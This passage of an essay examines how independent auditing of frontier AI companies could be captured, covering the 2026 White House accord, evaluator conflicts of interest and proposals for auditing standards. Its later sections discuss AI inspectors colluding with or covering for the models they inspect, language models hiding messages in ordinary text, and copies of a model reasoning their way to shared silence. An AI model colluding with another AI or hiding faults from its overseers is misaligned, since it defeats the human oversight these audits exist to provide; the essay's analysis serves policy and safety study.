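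The European Union's AI Act goes further. Member states designate independent "notified bodies" to assess some high-risk systems, such as facial recognition, but the company being assessed can usually choose which of these bodies to use. For general-purpose models, the Act lets the European Commission demand access and appoint its own experts.

### Auditors by New Year's Eve

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI). The accord asks for four layers, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026): internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates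 no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies write the standards that the auditors will apply, and these are due a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

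| Inspector | Who selects it | Who pays | Who grants access | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety team | The company | The company | The company | Managers, and the public if the company agrees |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, from its own funds | Anthropic | The public, apart from redactions |
| CAISSI | The US government | Taxpayers | Companies, voluntarily | The US government |
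| Auditor under the accord | The company | The company | The company | A committee of the company's board |

The arrangement in the last row resembles Gujarat's old system, in which plants chose and paid their own auditors. It may work better, since a board that fears a disaster or a lawsuit has its own reasons to want the truth, though it has less reason to want the public to know it.

### A small circle

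Few people know how to evaluate an advanced AI model, and many of them know each other. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI.

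A shared outlook doesn't always favour the company. Evaluators who fear AI may be harsher than a neutral inspector would be. But if a company's founders share those fears, the evaluators may also trust it more than its record justifies.

People also move between AI companies and the organizations that evaluate them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Miles Brundage, who founded the auditing institute AVERI, both used to work at OpenAI. Such moves give evaluators expertise they could hardly get elsewhere. Economists worry more about moves in the other direction, because a company can reward a lenient inspector with a job, as law firms seem to have done with patent examiners.

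Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites bank supervision as a precedent for embedding evaluators. The precedent is awkward because a supervisor at the New York Fed saw capture begin within three weeks.

### What stronger independence would require

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is a detailed proposal published eight months before the accord. It found that evaluators who see non-public information usually work under individually negotiated contracts, which the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

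Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose financial relationships and standardising auditors' terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They would also make people wait before moving between industry and auditing, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund, as in Gujarat, would stop an AI company from dismissing an auditor for a bad report. But Gujarat had hundreds of plants. An auditor assigned at random to one of six AI companies each year would return to each about every six years, and any company it offended would be one of only six possible future employers.

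The proposal also grades audits by how much confidence they deserve. The lowest of its four levels matches the best current practice, and the second is a near-term goal for the leading companies. Brundage and colleagues don't think the top two are feasible yet, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. An honest auditor with no conflict of interest could therefore still be deceived.

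One suggestion is to have an AI system summarise information that is too sensitive to show to an auditor. This would protect the company's trade secrets, but whoever controls the system would control what the auditor learns. If the system is a version of the model under inspection, the model would be producing the evidence used to assess it.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to keep AI auditors honest. It would be modelled on the board that oversees the accountants who audit US public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Several of the proposal's many contributors work for evaluators that would gain business from it. That doesn't make the recommendations wrong, and some of the recommendations would restrict evaluators.

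### Capture of AI policy

If government approves the standards, companies have a reason to influence it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how this might happen. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academic research and 9 information management. These are informed opinions about where capture might occur, and they predate the current US administration.

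*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a later study by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), tested one possible route to capture, in which companies bury regulators in technical material. It analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US regulatory proposals and requests for information about AI. If companies were using this route, their comments would probably cite the most sources. In comments of equal length, however, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues find little sign that comments alone lead to information capture. Their method can't detect influence through private meetings, donations or agenda-setting, the last of which Wei's experts mentioned most.

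OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A weaker executive order and a voluntary accord followed in 2026. The sequence doesn't prove capture, since Trump might have preferred light regulation anyway. Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter's warning that a rule can suit an industry even if the industry has captured no one.

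The evidence on CAISI is also mixed. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that the centre will soften its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre would test, has asked policymakers to give it more support.

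Some people see the risk of capture as a reason not to rely on a public regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that a central government regulator is a poor choice for reasons of both practicality and political economy. It proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify AI companies. Companies that chose to take part would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Capturing one certifier would leave the others untouched, so a company or politician could not control the rules for everyone as it could by capturing a single regulator.

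This argument depends on who chooses the certifier. Suppose each regulator or certifier has a 30 percent chance of being captured, independently of the others. With five certifiers instead of a single regulator, the chance that at least one is captured rises to 83 percent, and a company free to choose can look for that one. If the government assigned certifiers at random, a company would still have a 30 percent chance of getting a captured one, but the capture of one certifier wouldn't compromise the others. Protection from lawsuits makes a lenient certificate more valuable, which gives companies more reason to seek one. Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and much of the case for it depends on whether they work.

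### Would AI inspectors be harder to capture?

Human inspectors may not keep up with AI systems for long, whoever employs them. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that these systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The obvious response is to use AI systems as inspectors.

An AI inspector has no debts, no family to support and no later career in the industry. The principal can erase its memory after each case, record everything it writes and test it cheaply on thousands of planted violations. But Becker and Stigler's remedy, which is to pay inspectors enough that they fear losing their jobs, can't deter an inspector that has no use for money.

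The bribes an AI inspector would accept depend on what its training has led it to pursue, which its developers may not know exactly. If it seeks high scores, an inspectee could offer to reveal how the principal scores the inspector's reports. An AI inspector that a company builds to check its own model is no more independent of the company than the company's safety team is.

AI systems can already collude in some settings. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes simulations in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating, and studies in which language models hid messages in ordinary text. These results do not show how often an AI inspector would cover for the AI it inspects.

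### Many systems, similar mistakes

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that even systems far more capable than people need not collude. A joint deception is fragile because a single system can expose the others by reporting it. A principal can make collusion harder by training the systems differently, giving them different tasks and information, restricting their communication and rewarding them for finding each other's errors. Systems with no shared past or expected future would also lack the repeated dealings that sustain side contracts between people.

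Drexler's argument combines rotation, separation and the use of several inspectors, all of which the principal can impose more strictly on software than on people. Its weak point is that it requires the systems to really differ from one another. Current models provide evidence about whether they do, but far more capable models might behave differently.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. More capable models made more similar mistakes. When models acted as judges, they gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for differences in ability. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as right, even without collusion.

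An AI inspector from another company may still make many of the same errors as the model it inspects. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

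Extra AI inspectors therefore add less protection than you would expect from their number, as with human inspectors who fall for the same arguments. This doesn't show that the models were colluding, so it doesn't refute Drexler. However, a principal who has prevented every deal between AI systems may still have inspectors that share the inspectee's blind spots. A capable inspectee could also look for an argument that fools a copy of itself and expect it to work on its inspectors.

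### Rewarding the first to confess

Competition authorities break up cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses. The truck maker MAN revealed a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission and avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros. Idowu and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI systems, in which the first to report a collusive scheme, with records to prove it, escapes the penalty, and those that report later get less leniency. The penalty could be a lower reward in training, the loss of tools or memory, or exclusion from further work. They also suggest dedicated whistleblower systems that look for collusion among other AI systems.

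Suppose an AI inspector and the AI it inspects each gain 10 by hiding a fault. The first to report it gains 15 instead, and the other loses 50. Each therefore does better by reporting first, whether it expects the other to report or to stay silent.

This reasoning may fail if the two are copies of the same model, because each might conclude that the other will make the same choice. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, so its expected payoff is (15 − 50)/2 = −17.5. If both stay silent, each gains 10, so copies that reason this way would stay silent. Current models may or may not do so, but the possibility is another reason not to let a model inspect its own copies.

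Penalties also need a detectable offence and an identifiable offender. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a penalty for prices above the market average almost eliminated collusion between pricing programs. A program can measure a price directly, but an inspector's silence looks the same whether the inspector is hiding a fault or has found none. Developers can also easily copy, alter or restart a model, so it's unclear who bears the punishment when a slightly changed version replaces it. A whistleblower system rewarded for every report has the same incentive to invent violations as a human inspector on commission.
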